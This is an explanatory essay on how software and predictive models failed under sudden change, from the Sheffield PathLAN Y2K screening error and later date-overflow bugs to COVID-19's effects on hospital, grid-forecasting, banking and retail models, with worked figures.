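The immunology department of the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield ran Down's syndrome blood tests for nine hospitals in the north of England and the Midlands. Women usually had the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy. A program called PathLAN combined the blood results with the mother's age, her weight and the length of the pregnancy to calculate each woman's chance of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. Women with a high chance could decide whether to have amniocentesis, a more conclusive test with a small risk of miscarriage.

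The mother's age strongly affects this calculation. A later official specification, *Software requirements for Down’s syndrome (T21), Edwards’ syndrome (T18) and Patau’s syndrome*, describes the usual method. The program starts with odds based on her age and multiplies them by a factor that depends on how well the blood results fit an affected pregnancy, much like the Bayes correction for a changed rate of fraud.

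From 4 January 2000, PathLAN calculated women's ages wrongly but kept producing results that looked normal. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reports that a 32-year-old woman was told her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome was 1 in 570, when the correct figure was 1 in 150. Since her blood results had not changed, the wrong age must have cut her starting odds to about a quarter of what they should have been. Both figures are believable for a pregnant woman, so nobody could have spotted the fault from her result alone.

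The laboratory tested about 4,000 women before it found the error on 24 May. It had wrongly told 154 of them that they were at low risk. Most were over 35, as one would expect, because their age should have put them in the high-risk group. By 24 May, the 154 women were 18 to 35 weeks pregnant. Four of them later gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

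The error lasted for 20 weeks even though staff saw signs of it. According to The Independent, an inquiry report overseen by the regional director of public health, Lindsey Davies, found that the screening service's past success had led to overconfidence, and that staff had accepted the warning signs as tolerable errors. When results looked odd, the hospital "just thought it was a different mixture of women coming through". The staff had mistaken a software fault for covariate shift. They could have checked this by comparing the ages of the women tested in 2000 with the ages of those tested in 1999, or by working out a few ages by hand.

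Both newspaper reports say that a routine audit found the fault, whereas Thomas says it was discovered after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The audit is more plausible because hardly any of the affected babies could have been born by 24 May. A woman tested in her 18th week on 4 January would have been only about 38 weeks pregnant by then.

No other British hospital used PathLAN for this purpose, so the error affected only women tested by one laboratory. If every laboratory in the country had used it, they would all have started making the same mistake in the same week. Comparing their results would not have revealed it, because the share of high-risk results would have fallen everywhere at once.

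### Later date faults and the 2038 limit

New kinds of date faults appeared after Y2K. On 1 January 2010, some mobile phones began dating text messages 2016. Many devices store each decimal digit of a number separately, so the code for 10 is a 1 followed by a 0. Software that reads this code as an ordinary binary number gets 16. The mistake had stayed hidden until 2010 because the two methods agree for every number from 0 to 9. The same kind of error disabled up to 20 million German bank cards.

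On 1 January 2022, the 2016 and 2019 versions of Microsoft's email software, Exchange Server, stopped delivering messages at many organisations. One of the software's scanning components wrote the date as a ten-digit number that began with the last two digits of the year, followed by the month. It stored this number as a signed 32-bit integer, a common format that can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. Dates up to the end of 2021 fitted because the highest began with 2112, but the first number of 2022, 2,201,010,001, was too large. The component failed to load, and email piled up in queues.

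The 2038 limit comes from the same format. Many systems measure time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and a signed 32-bit integer holding that count reaches its maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count typically wraps around to its lowest value, which represents a time in December 1901. Wider integers remove the limit in practice, but every program, file and device that handles the count has to use them.

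Most Y2K failures happened at local midnight, so engineers in America could watch the date change in New Zealand many hours earlier. The count of seconds that causes the 2038 fault is the same everywhere, so affected systems will reach the limit at the same moment. Some will encounter the fault sooner because they calculate future dates. A program that calculates the last payment on a new 30-year mortgage has needed dates beyond the limit since 2008.

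The Senate committee did not expect pervasive problems in 2038 because it thought Y2K came from a widespread programming habit, while later dates involved the limits of particular systems. It also expected the publicity around Y2K to keep programmers alert. The Exchange failure is evidence against relying on alertness, because one of the world's largest software companies overlooked the limit of the same number format 22 years after Y2K.

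### What carries over to learned models

Engineers can test for date faults by moving the clock forward because only one input has to change and they know the right answer. For example, a woman who was 34 in December is 34 or 35 in January. To test in 2019 how a fraud model would perform during a lockdown, a bank would have had to guess what payments customers would make and which of them would be fraudulent, so the test would have been only as reliable as those guesses.

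A clock test can still check part of a learned system. Ordinary code calculates some of a fraud model's inputs from dates, and if that code returns a wrong age, the model will use it, as PathLAN did. An engineer can run the same records with the clock set before and after a critical date and look for score changes that the passage of time doesn't explain. However, the test doesn't simulate changes in people's habits, and a language model may misjudge the current date even when the clock is correct.

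Clock tests also miss faults that arise between systems. Thomas himself had audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic service, yet the equipment that reports visibility on its runways failed at 4 a.m. on 1 January. In a routine check, it found that it disagreed with the master computer about the date, and it shut down. (Nobody was flying that morning, and the weather was fine.)

Learned models differ most from the programs of the 1990s in how they can be repaired. Automated tools could search millions of lines of code for two-digit years, and programmers could write the correct rule before anyone needed it. A learned model's assumption that people go to restaurants and offices is not written in any line of code, so tools cannot search for it in the same way. Even with a year's notice of the lockdown, the model's owner could not have retrained it in advance, because there were no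 labelled lockdown payments to train it on.

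## COVID-19 measured in hospitals and power grids

Hospitals and grid operators record the outcomes their models predict, so researchers could later measure how the accuracy of particular models changed in the spring of 2020. Some got much worse within weeks, others lost only a little accuracy, and at least one seems to have improved.

### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to recognise early. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, that scores patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high enough. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts between November 2019 and April 2020 in four health systems, in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis. They allowed at most one alert per patient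 per day and lined up the weekly figures by the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases:

| Days since the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| −14 to −8 | 10,001 | 956 | 10% |
| −7 to −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
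| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share was also 9% or 10% in the five weeks before these. It more than doubled from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after, then levelled off at 23%. Over those six weeks, the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, while the number of alerts rose by 43%.

Part of the share's rise came from patients staying away from planned operations. Few of these patients have sepsis, so without them, the patients who set off alerts make up more of the total. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The drop in patients can therefore explain at most 5 of the 11 percentage points, and additional alerts explain the rest. The additional alerts came after the drop in patients, so a hospital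 that tracked only the number of alerts would have seen nothing unusual until two weeks after its first case.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Staff then had to rely on their own judgement while caring for many very ill patients.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so their figures are good evidence of extra work for staff but don't show that the model made more mistakes. Many of the alerts may have been correct, because more than a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care. Even a correct alert could mislead staff, since many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection and COVID-19 is viral.

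The alert counts also don't separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of facing the same disease. All 24 hospitals had both in common, and the study did not count alerts from any other sepsis model on the same wards. Even with the same model, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied among the smaller ones.

### Emergency admissions in Southampton

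When a nurse first assesses a patient in the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital, a model by Duckworth and colleagues estimates how likely the hospital is to admit that patient. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. The researchers had records of 82,402 adult visits between April 2019 and April 2020, including whether each patient was admitted. They trained the model on the earliest 40,309 visits, then tested it on the next 37,367 and separately on the 4,726 after the national lockdown of 23 March 2020.

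The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 during it. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the model remained useful.

The inputs changed much more than the accuracy did. Far fewer people walked in, and fewer came with wounds or head injuries. The average patient was older, and staff recorded vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate much more often. To see how this affected the model, the researchers calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. Breathing rate and means of arrival became more important during the first wave, while the patient's recorded complaint became less important.

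The complaint became less useful partly because the hospital's record system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff chose vague ones such as "unwell adult". A COVID-19 category was added later, but the old model had never encountered it and treated it as missing information.

Average precision, a common performance measure that reflects how often the patients a model flags need admission, rose during the pandemic even though the model hadn't improved. A larger share of the people who came were ill enough to be admitted, so any flag was more likely to be right. With the threshold set to catch three quarters of admissions, the model gave more false alarms among the patients the hospital sent home, so a manager who watched only precision would have misjudged its performance.

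### Models that held up

The University of Michigan, which paused its sepsis alerts, was also testing a model that predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, fitted to 175,934 hospital stays between 2013 and 2017. Its monthly AUROC was slightly higher during COVID-19 than before, except in April 2020, which had too few cases for a reliable figure.

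Ötles and colleagues hypothesize that the pandemic made the task easier, which is plausible. Official guidelines count an infection as acquired in the hospital if the patient first tests positive on the third day or later, but some of these patients brought the bacterium with them. To predict an infection that was truly acquired in the hospital, a model has to identify patients who are susceptible and will also be exposed, whereas for patients who already carry the bacterium, it only has to identify who is susceptible. Staff took more precautions against contact during the pandemic, which probably prevented some infections inside the hospital and so made the easier cases a larger share of the total.

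The model's probabilities did get worse. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rose from 0.163 in the year to June 2020 to 0.186 in the following year, on data extracted in the same way. Lower scores are better. The probabilities were far too high in both years. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, so predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored about 0.007. The change would have affected a hospital that relied on the probabilities, but not one that used the model only to rank its patients.

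Another model showed no loss of performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital tool for deciding on blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 between October 2021 and September 2022, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range from its original tests. The hospital's patients that year included 328 people with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. However, the monitoring began a year and a half after the first lockdowns, so it could not have detected a brief failure in 2020.

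The largest study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to score more than 5 million people a year for their risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. Several of the agency's offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. The model's performance did not change significantly between the December 2016 and December 2018 scores. Between the December 2019 and December 2020 scores, the share of flagged veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, which corresponds to about 7,100 more false alarms.

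Much of this was a change in the base rate. Since the model always flags a tenth of the veterans, three quantities determine how often its flags are right:

share of flags that are right = share of cases caught × outcome rate / share flagged

For the December 2019 scores, 15.7% of flags were right (0.502 × 0.0313 / 0.10). A year later, the outcome rate had fallen from 3.13% to 2.97%. If the model had still caught 50.2% of cases, 14.9% of flags would have been right, so the lower outcome rate accounts for more than half of the loss. The rest came from a drop in the share of cases caught, to 48.0%, which could be due to chance.

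The December 2019 scores are also an imperfect baseline, because their 90-day window ran into March 2020, when the pandemic had begun. The study's counts for December 2018 imply that 18.4% of flags were correct and that the model caught 47% of cases, slightly less than during the pandemic. The model's ranking of veterans therefore barely changed. Deaths and hospital stays became rarer, perhaps because people avoided hospitals, although only the last weeks of the December 2019 window fell in the pandemic. The drop in deaths and hospital stays would also explain why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted most.

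### Why lockdown broke demand forecasts

Grid operators can store little electricity compared with what people use, so they have to match production to demand. They use demand forecasts to decide a day ahead which power stations will run. The forecasting models usually rely on the weather, the calendar and recent demand.

These inputs work because people have regular habits. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares electricity demand in Boston on weekdays with similar weather. The curves for 18 February 2019 and 18 February 2020 are similar. On 20 March 2019, demand had two clear peaks. On the same date in 2020, days after the city told people to stay at home, it was almost flat, with a small peak in the early evening.

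During France's COVID-19 lockdown, electricity demand on weekdays came to resemble demand on Saturdays. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the kind of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. This generalized additive model adds together separate curves for things like temperature and time of year. It also multiplies the previous day's demand by a number that depends on the day of the week. That number is high for Mondays because demand normally rises after a quiet Sunday. In lockdown Mondays were quiet too, so the model forecast too much demand. When the researchers refitted the model to lockdown data, the multiplier for Mondays dropped the most, and the one for Saturdays rose because Saturday no longer followed a busy Friday.

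They had trained the original model on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error more than tripled in the first month of lockdown:

| Model | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April 2020 | 16 April to 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Daily updating | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Daily updating with a reset at lockdown | n/a | 2.73% | 1.62% |
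| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so all these errors are probably smaller than they would be in daily operation.

The results for the forecasts that operators published were more mixed. On the days that Chen and colleagues sampled, California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020. Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high. Chen and colleagues describe the errors as larger in both places, but by these figures Germany's error changed direction and shrank. Operators had been correcting their models by hand for weeks by April 2020, which may have helped.

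### Updating a model as errors arrive

A grid operator has one great advantage over a bank that waits a week for its fraud labels, because it knows how much electricity people used within about a day. Obst and colleagues used this to correct the French model continuously. They kept the shape of each curve fixed and adjusted only its size, since a few days of lockdown are too little data for learning new curves. That left ten coefficients to update for each half-hour of the day. One of their methods, the Kalman filter, repeats the same steps every day:

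1. Forecast the next day's demand with the current coefficients.
2. When the real demand comes in, subtract the forecast from it to get the error.
3. Multiply the error by a factor called the gain, and move the coefficients by that amount.
4. Recalculate how uncertain the coefficients are, which determines the next gain.

With a single coefficient that represents the usual level of demand, the formulas are:

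gain = P / (P + σ²)

new coefficient = old coefficient + gain × error

new P = P × (1 − gain) + Q

Here P is the uncertainty about the coefficient, σ² is the size of ordinary random variation in demand, and Q is how much the coefficient may drift in a day. The filter hardly adjusts the coefficient after an error when P is small compared with σ², but it adjusts more as P grows, because more of the error is likely to come from a wrong coefficient.

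Suppose demand at 8 p.m. is normally 60 gigawatts and a lockdown cuts it to 50. Years of stable data have brought P down to 1, σ² is 9 and Q is zero. The first gain is 0.1, so the forecast moves from 60 to 59. After four days it's still at 56.9. Now suppose the operator raises P to 9 on the day the lockdown begins, which makes the model give less weight to past data. The first gain is then 0.5, and the forecast falls to 55, 53.3, 52.5 and 52 over the same four days.

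A permanently high gain would also react quickly, but in ordinary weeks it would make the forecast follow random variation. The study's best single model in the first month therefore combined a moderate daily drift with one large reset at the start of lockdown. Its error averaged 2.73% in that month and 1.62% over the next seven weeks, not far above the normal 1.39%. Part of the improvement came from people's behaviour settling by the second month, since even the model without updating improved.

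A method that learns from its errors can't help until it has made some. To cover the first days, Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed and applied the same changes, scaled up, to the French one. On 16 and 17 March its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the model with the reset and 3,005 for the ordinary model. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and between mid-April and June the forecasts were worse with the Italian corrections than without them. The approach also depended on the lockdowns starting on different dates, so it couldn't help with a trigger event that reached every country on the same day.

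The weighted mix in the table combines about a dozen models and gives more weight to those that have recently helped. One of them, which treats every day as a Saturday, forecast poorly by itself. But adding it cut the mix's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its forecasts were too low while the others' were too high. In the terms of the reliability models, its errors had a negative covariance with the others', which Littlewood thought might be very rare.

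### Adding data on people's movements

Chen and colleagues gave their model an input that changed along with people's behaviour, instead of correcting the model after its errors. They used Google's figures on visits to places such as shops, stations and workplaces, and Apple's figures on requests for directions. The reasoning is that these figures indicate where people are, which affects how much electricity they use. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) also argues for using such data but warns that varied records of movement are hard to obtain.

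Researchers tested four versions of a neural network for forecasting electricity demand in 12 regions of the United States and Europe during the first half of May 2020. Networks trained on data from 2018 and 2019 had errors between 6.6% and 22.7%, compared with a typical 2–4% before the pandemic. Retraining on data from 15 February to 30 April 2020 made the forecasts worse in seven of the 12 regions. Eleven weeks of data was too little, and the retrained networks had much larger errors in the second week of the test than in the first.

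Networks trained on the same short period with the movement data added beat the original network in every region. The researchers then trained the networks for similar regions together, sharing the first three layers and keeping the final ones separate, and errors fell to between 1.6% and 5.2%. Sharing helped because the regions were at different stages of lockdown, so a network for Seattle could learn from what happened in Boston. It also meant that a fault in the shared layers would affect the whole group.

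The reported fourfold average improvement is partly due to a weak baseline. In France, the original network's error was 22.7% and the best version's was 4.1%. The EDF-style model without updating averaged 3.12% over a period that includes the same two weeks. The two studies used different weather data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests the original network was a poor stand-in for a working forecasting system.

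### When 2020 became training data

A year later, forecasters had plenty of pandemic data, but that data could distort their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts electricity demand by adding 1% for growth to the figure for the same week last year. If lockdown cut demand by 20% in April 2020 and demand is back to normal in April 2021, the forecast will be about 19% too low. A model that learns seasonal patterns from four years of records will also tend to forecast too low, but by less, because only one of its four springs was under lockdown.

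Between 18 January and 16 February 2021, researchers competed to forecast demand at an undisclosed location with an average load of about 1,100 megawatts. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, compared several ways of handling the data since the first lockdown. These are some of the average errors, in megawatts:

| Treatment of data since early 2020 | Past demand only | Linear | Additive | Neural network |
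|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Reset in March 2020, then equal weight to every day | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Continuous rapid updating | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The reset with equal weights had been among the best methods during the French lockdown, with errors of 2.79% in the first month and 1.59% afterwards. By early 2021 it did worse than no updating for three of the four types of model, probably because it treated everything since March 2020 as one stable period. That period included a lockdown, a reopening and a second winter of the pandemic. Continuous updating avoided this problem by giving less weight to older data.

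Inputs taken from past data cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. The winners noticed that demand on 5 February had been unusually low for three years running, perhaps because of a local holiday, so they lowered their forecast for that day. A week later they also had to correct the recorded demand for 5 February, because their models would otherwise have treated it as the previous week's normal level. In the same way, a model that uses demand from a year earlier treats lockdown demand as normal if there was a lockdown at that time.

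Some inputs to the veterans' risk model count hospital stays and doctor visits over the previous months or years, so a person who postponed care in 2020 could look healthier in December than they were. The share of veterans with a recorded diagnosis of dementia fell from 4.4% to 3.9% that year, and the share with a recorded diagnosis of metastatic cancer fell from 8.5% to 7.9%. Deaths may explain part of these declines, and missed appointments probably do too.

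Data from the pandemic also went out of date quickly. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* describes a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die. The model was trained on patients up to October, and it performed worse on patients from November and December than a test with randomly mixed dates had suggested.

This makes it hard to decide which recent weeks to trust. During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method in response to the latest results. They won with an average error of 10.84 megawatts, but later calculated that sticking with their original method would have reduced it to 10.51.

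### Separating the pandemic from other changes

Comparing the same model before and after an event can show that its performance changed and roughly when. The comparison is more convincing if performance had long been stable, as it was week by week in Southampton and for the veterans' model up to its December 2018 scores. But other things also change between the two periods.

In the competition data, the linear model's error rose from 19.9 megawatts in January and February 2020 to 22.8 a year later. Over the same year, the error of the model that used only past demand fell from 27.0 to 14.6 without any updating, so demand in the second period must have been easier to predict, at least from its own recent past. The linear model went from clearly the better of the two to clearly the worse, and the small rise in its error understates how much the model had deteriorated.

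In the Michigan infection study, the comparison was misleading in the opposite direction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.778 in the year to June 2020 to 0.767 in the following year, when it ran on live data. It would be natural to blame the pandemic. But when Ötles and colleagues extracted the second year's data again from the research database they had used for the first, the AUROC was 0.783. The passage of time had raised it by 0.005, and the live data system had lowered it by 0.016. Doctors' orders for drugs often changed after the live system had read them, for example, and the system failed to run on 10 of 356 days. All of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have put them down to the wrong cause. (The first year also included the first wave of COVID-19, so it wasn't a clean baseline anyway.)

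The hospital studies provide little evidence of how strongly failures in different places are linked. Estimating that requires outcomes from many deployments over the same weeks. Wong and colleagues studied 24 hospitals but had no outcomes, and Kolla and colleagues reported outcomes only for the country as a whole.

The test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to showing separate models failing at once. They trained each of their 12 original networks on its own region's demand, and in the same two weeks of May 2020 all 12 had errors well above the usual range and consistently forecast too much demand. Sharing a design and the same kinds of input may have made the networks more alike than the models of 12 independent companies would be. But none of them had seen another region's data, so the main thing they had in common was that their training data came from a time when people still went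 to work.

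## What banks, retailers and airlines reported in 2020

Businesses rarely publish their models' errors. Most claims that the pandemic made commercial models fail come from surveys of managers and from companies' own reports, and many of those companies sold software for fixing such models.

### The Bank of England survey

The best of these sources is the Bank of England's August 2020 survey, because it put the same questions to most of the industry. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that 17 British banks and nine foreign banks operating in Britain took part, together holding about 88% of UK bank assets. One question asked how the pandemic had affected the banks' existing applications in ten areas, including model performance, and banks could report a large or small effect, positive or negative, in each. Nine of the 26 banks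 (about 35%) reported that their models' performance had suffered.

Seventeen banks with a model in use did not report harm, which suggests that the pandemic did not break every model. But the survey doesn't show what share of models got worse. A bank with one failing model out of fifty could give the same answer as a bank where all fifty had failed. Each bank also counts once whatever its size, so the nine that reported harm could hold most of the industry's assets or very little of them. The answers also don't show how much money was lost or how many decisions were wrong.

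The 35% may also be too low, because banks can report only the failures they notice. A credit model's mistakes show up when borrowers stop paying, but in 2020 lenders let many people postpone their mortgage payments. The government also guaranteed all the money businesses borrowed under its Bounce Back Loan scheme, which drew more than 1.6 million applications by October, and banks did not assess those applicants' creditworthiness. A credit model could therefore have become much worse by August without producing unexpected losses.

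Bholat and colleagues think that rising unemployment and postponed mortgage payments probably caused the decline, and they note that banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too. Some lenders changed their rules instead of their models. JPMorgan Chase raised the credit score it required for new mortgages to 700 and the minimum down payment to 20%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*. An executive at another company said that it still modelled customers as it had before the pandemic and then added a risk factor. This resembles the Bayes correction for a changed base rate, except that the company had to guess the factor. It also assumes that the model still ranks borrowers correctly, which may be wrong if the pandemic put waiters out of work but not accountants.

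Small banks responded to the pandemic by buying more data, infrastructure and ready-made models from outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warn that many banks using the same supplier and model could create risks for the whole financial system. The pandemic affected many separate models, and it gave some banks a reason to adopt shared components that would make their models more likely to fail together in the next shock.

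### Forecasting what people would buy

In early 2020, COVID-19 products such as toilet paper and masks displaced phone cases, phone chargers and Lego from Amazon's top ten searches within days, according to Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review. Amazon normally uses algorithms to predict how much of each product will sell and when to restock. In March it ran short of toilet paper and bottled water, and Gizmodo reported that one- and two-day deliveries were several days late. These shortages are weak evidence of bad forecasts, because even a perfect forecast in March could not have increased the supply of toilet paper by April.

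All the managers whom MIT Sloan Management Review interviewed described an almost immediate move from prediction to simple reports of what was happening. One said that his company's automated forecasting models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". A model that relies on the time of year can keep forecasting normal sales while shops are closed. When they reopen, the weeks of zeros can lead a model that relies on recent sales to forecast almost nothing.

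Many companies paused their forecasting models and used moving averages or the previous day's shipments instead. Others kept theirs running to learn from the models' mistakes. The clothing manufacturer Hanesbrands had more than 100,000 models, and the manager in charge of them began checking the list of unusual results every week instead of every month. A consumer goods manufacturer eventually used the models it kept for hurricanes.

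A simple fallback, such as forecasting from yesterday's sales, works poorly at the end of a rush, because a household that buys three months' worth of toilet paper in March will buy none in April. Kahn (2020), in *This is not a drill*, pointed out that a human analyst would expect this slump but a model trained on the rush would not predict it. He also reported a suggestion that companies keep two types of model, an efficient one for ordinary times and a sturdier, less efficient one for extreme events. The hurricane models came close to this, but the company started using them only once its staff understood what was happening.

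### How Instacart repaired its stock model

The grocery delivery company Instacart gave the most detailed account of a commercial model failing. Its customers order online, and its shoppers collect the goods from ordinary supermarkets. Nobody reserves the goods, so Instacart uses a model to estimate the chance that a shopper will find each item on the shelf.

Vanian (2020), *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that Instacart's main measure of this model fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March. By June it had recovered to about 85%. Vanian describes the measure as a form of accuracy, but it seems to track the share of ordered items that shoppers found. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, its chief technology officer also mentions a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found. That share depends on what stores have in stock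 as well as on the model. A good model keeps it high by hiding items that have probably sold out, but it can't prevent items from selling out between the order and the shopper's visit. Some of the recovery probably came from fuller shelves.

Instacart's main repair was to train the model on more recent data. The chief technology officer said that the company had cut the period from 30 days to a week, and sometimes to three days, whereas Vanian reported a cut from several weeks to at most ten days. A simple average illustrates why this helps. Suppose shoppers normally find flour in a certain shop 95% of the time, until a rush cuts this to 20%. Three days into the rush, the averages would be:

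| Period used | Estimated chance of finding flour |
|---|---|
| Last 30 days | 88% |
| Last 7 days | 63% |
| Last 3 days | 20% |

The shortest period gives the right answer here but leaves the least data. If shoppers look for flour in that shop once a day, the estimate rests on three visits, and a single lucky find would raise it from zero to 33%. The French grid forecasters faced the same trade-off when they decided how much weight to give each new error. Instacart also began running the model every hour and more than doubled the number of products the model covers.

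Instacart later described an even faster remedy. The company sells an item only if the model estimates that the chance of finding it is above a threshold, and staff can change the threshold without retraining the model. In Instacart's example, customers can still order flour when the model uses the last seven days of data and the threshold is 60%. Raising the threshold to 70% removes flour immediately, but it also removes every item that shoppers actually find 65% of the time. Instacart can set different thresholds for different shops, places and types of product, so it can respond to a rush on flour without reducing the choice of vegetables. It later saw similar but smaller problems during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

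The stock model was one of several that failed at Instacart. The company also used a chain of models to predict demand, estimate how many orders its shoppers could handle and assign deliveries. Queues outside shops and changed opening hours disrupted all of these models, even though they did quite different jobs.

### Fraud alerts on honest purchases

Many fraud models flag payments that are unusual for the customer. During lockdown, millions of honest customers made such payments, for example when they first ordered groceries online.

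Even a small rise in false alarms creates a lot of work, because honest payments far outnumber frauds. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 700 of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.2% of the honest payments, or about 2,000. Investigators have 2,700 alerts to check, of which 26% are frauds. If lockdown doubles the share of honest payments that the model flags, and the model still catches 70% of frauds, there will be 4,700 alerts, of which 15% are frauds.

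The research firm Omdia interviewed executives at 110 banks in Europe, Brazil and North America at the end of 2020, and 69% said that the pandemic had made their false alarms worse. Mayo (2021), in *Fraud and AML compliance platform strategies*, concludes that most banks had more alerts to investigate whether or not they faced more fraud. Omdia's 69% is about twice the Bank of England's 35%, but the two are compatible because Omdia asked about one type of error and included alerts from hand-written rules as well as from machine learning.

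Most companies that make fraud models said their models had continued to work. Featurespace saw payments without the physical card rise by 81% between the start of March and the start of April. In *Only The Adaptive Survive*, its founder, David Excell, claims that the company's profiles of customers' behaviour began adapting within 48 hours of the lockdowns, which kept fraud detection rates stable. The claim is plausible, since a profile that updates after every payment will soon treat buying groceries online as normal. But false alarms can rise sharply while the detection rate stays stable, as the example shows, and Excell gives no figures for either.

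The software company Teradata made a similar claim to Gizmodo. It said that mobile payments at one client, which it would not name, had increased fifteen-fold, and that it had adapted its banking models and kept them accurate. Teradata gave no error rates from before and after, so nobody outside the company can check this.

Andy Renshaw of Feedzai says in FF News' *Cracking or coping?* that the company's fraud models were more stable than it had feared because they had already handled spikes such as Black Friday. Customers still paid many of the same merchants, and frauds still looked unusual next to normal purchases. This is a reasonable argument for models whose training data contain several such spikes. However, the lockdown lasted for weeks and had no precedent in the data, while Black Friday lasts a few days and recurs every year, so a model can learn its pattern from past records.

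The French bank data described earlier fit Renshaw's account poorly, since a standard fraud model did much worse on payments from 2020 than on those from 2018. But nobody had updated that model in between, whereas a vendor's staff would have spent the spring adjusting theirs. Given that difference, both results could be typical.

### Prices for flights and homes

Airlines use revenue-management systems to decide how many seats to sell cheaply and how many to keep for passengers who book late and pay more. In the simplest version, the airline keeps a seat as long as

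full fare × chance of selling the seat at the full fare > discount fare

If the fares are $400 and $100, the airline should keep a seat as long as the chance of selling it at the full fare is above 25%. Suppose similar past flights averaged 30 late bookings, with a standard deviation of 10. The system would then keep about 36 seats. If a pandemic cuts late bookings to three, 33 of those seats will be empty when the plane leaves.

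This mistake costs an airline money only if somebody would have bought the seats at the discount fare. In April 2020 hardly anyone was flying at any price, so the systems can't have caused much of the revenue loss that spring. The mistake would cost more during a recovery if holidaymakers return before business travellers. In the earlier study of an airline's prices for extras, passengers' willingness to buy had changed, but the study didn't cover fares.

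People often cite the American property company Zillow as a clearer case of a pricing model causing a loss. Through its Zillow Offers service, it bought, renovated and resold homes. On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far more unpredictable than expected. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow lost about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow also planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff.

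The forecasts could have caused such a loss without being very wrong. Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter, so the loss comes to about $31,000 per home. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company hoped to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. Zillow therefore overpaid by roughly 8%, or less if part of the loss was on homes it had bought earlier.

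The loss was large because the errors went in the same direction. All of the homes were exposed to the same housing market, so one wrong assumption about where prices were heading affected thousands of purchases. If each price had instead been wrong by about 8% at random, some homes would have been bargains, and the average error over 9,680 homes would have been less than 0.1%. Sellers may have added to the loss, because they were more likely to accept offers that were too high.

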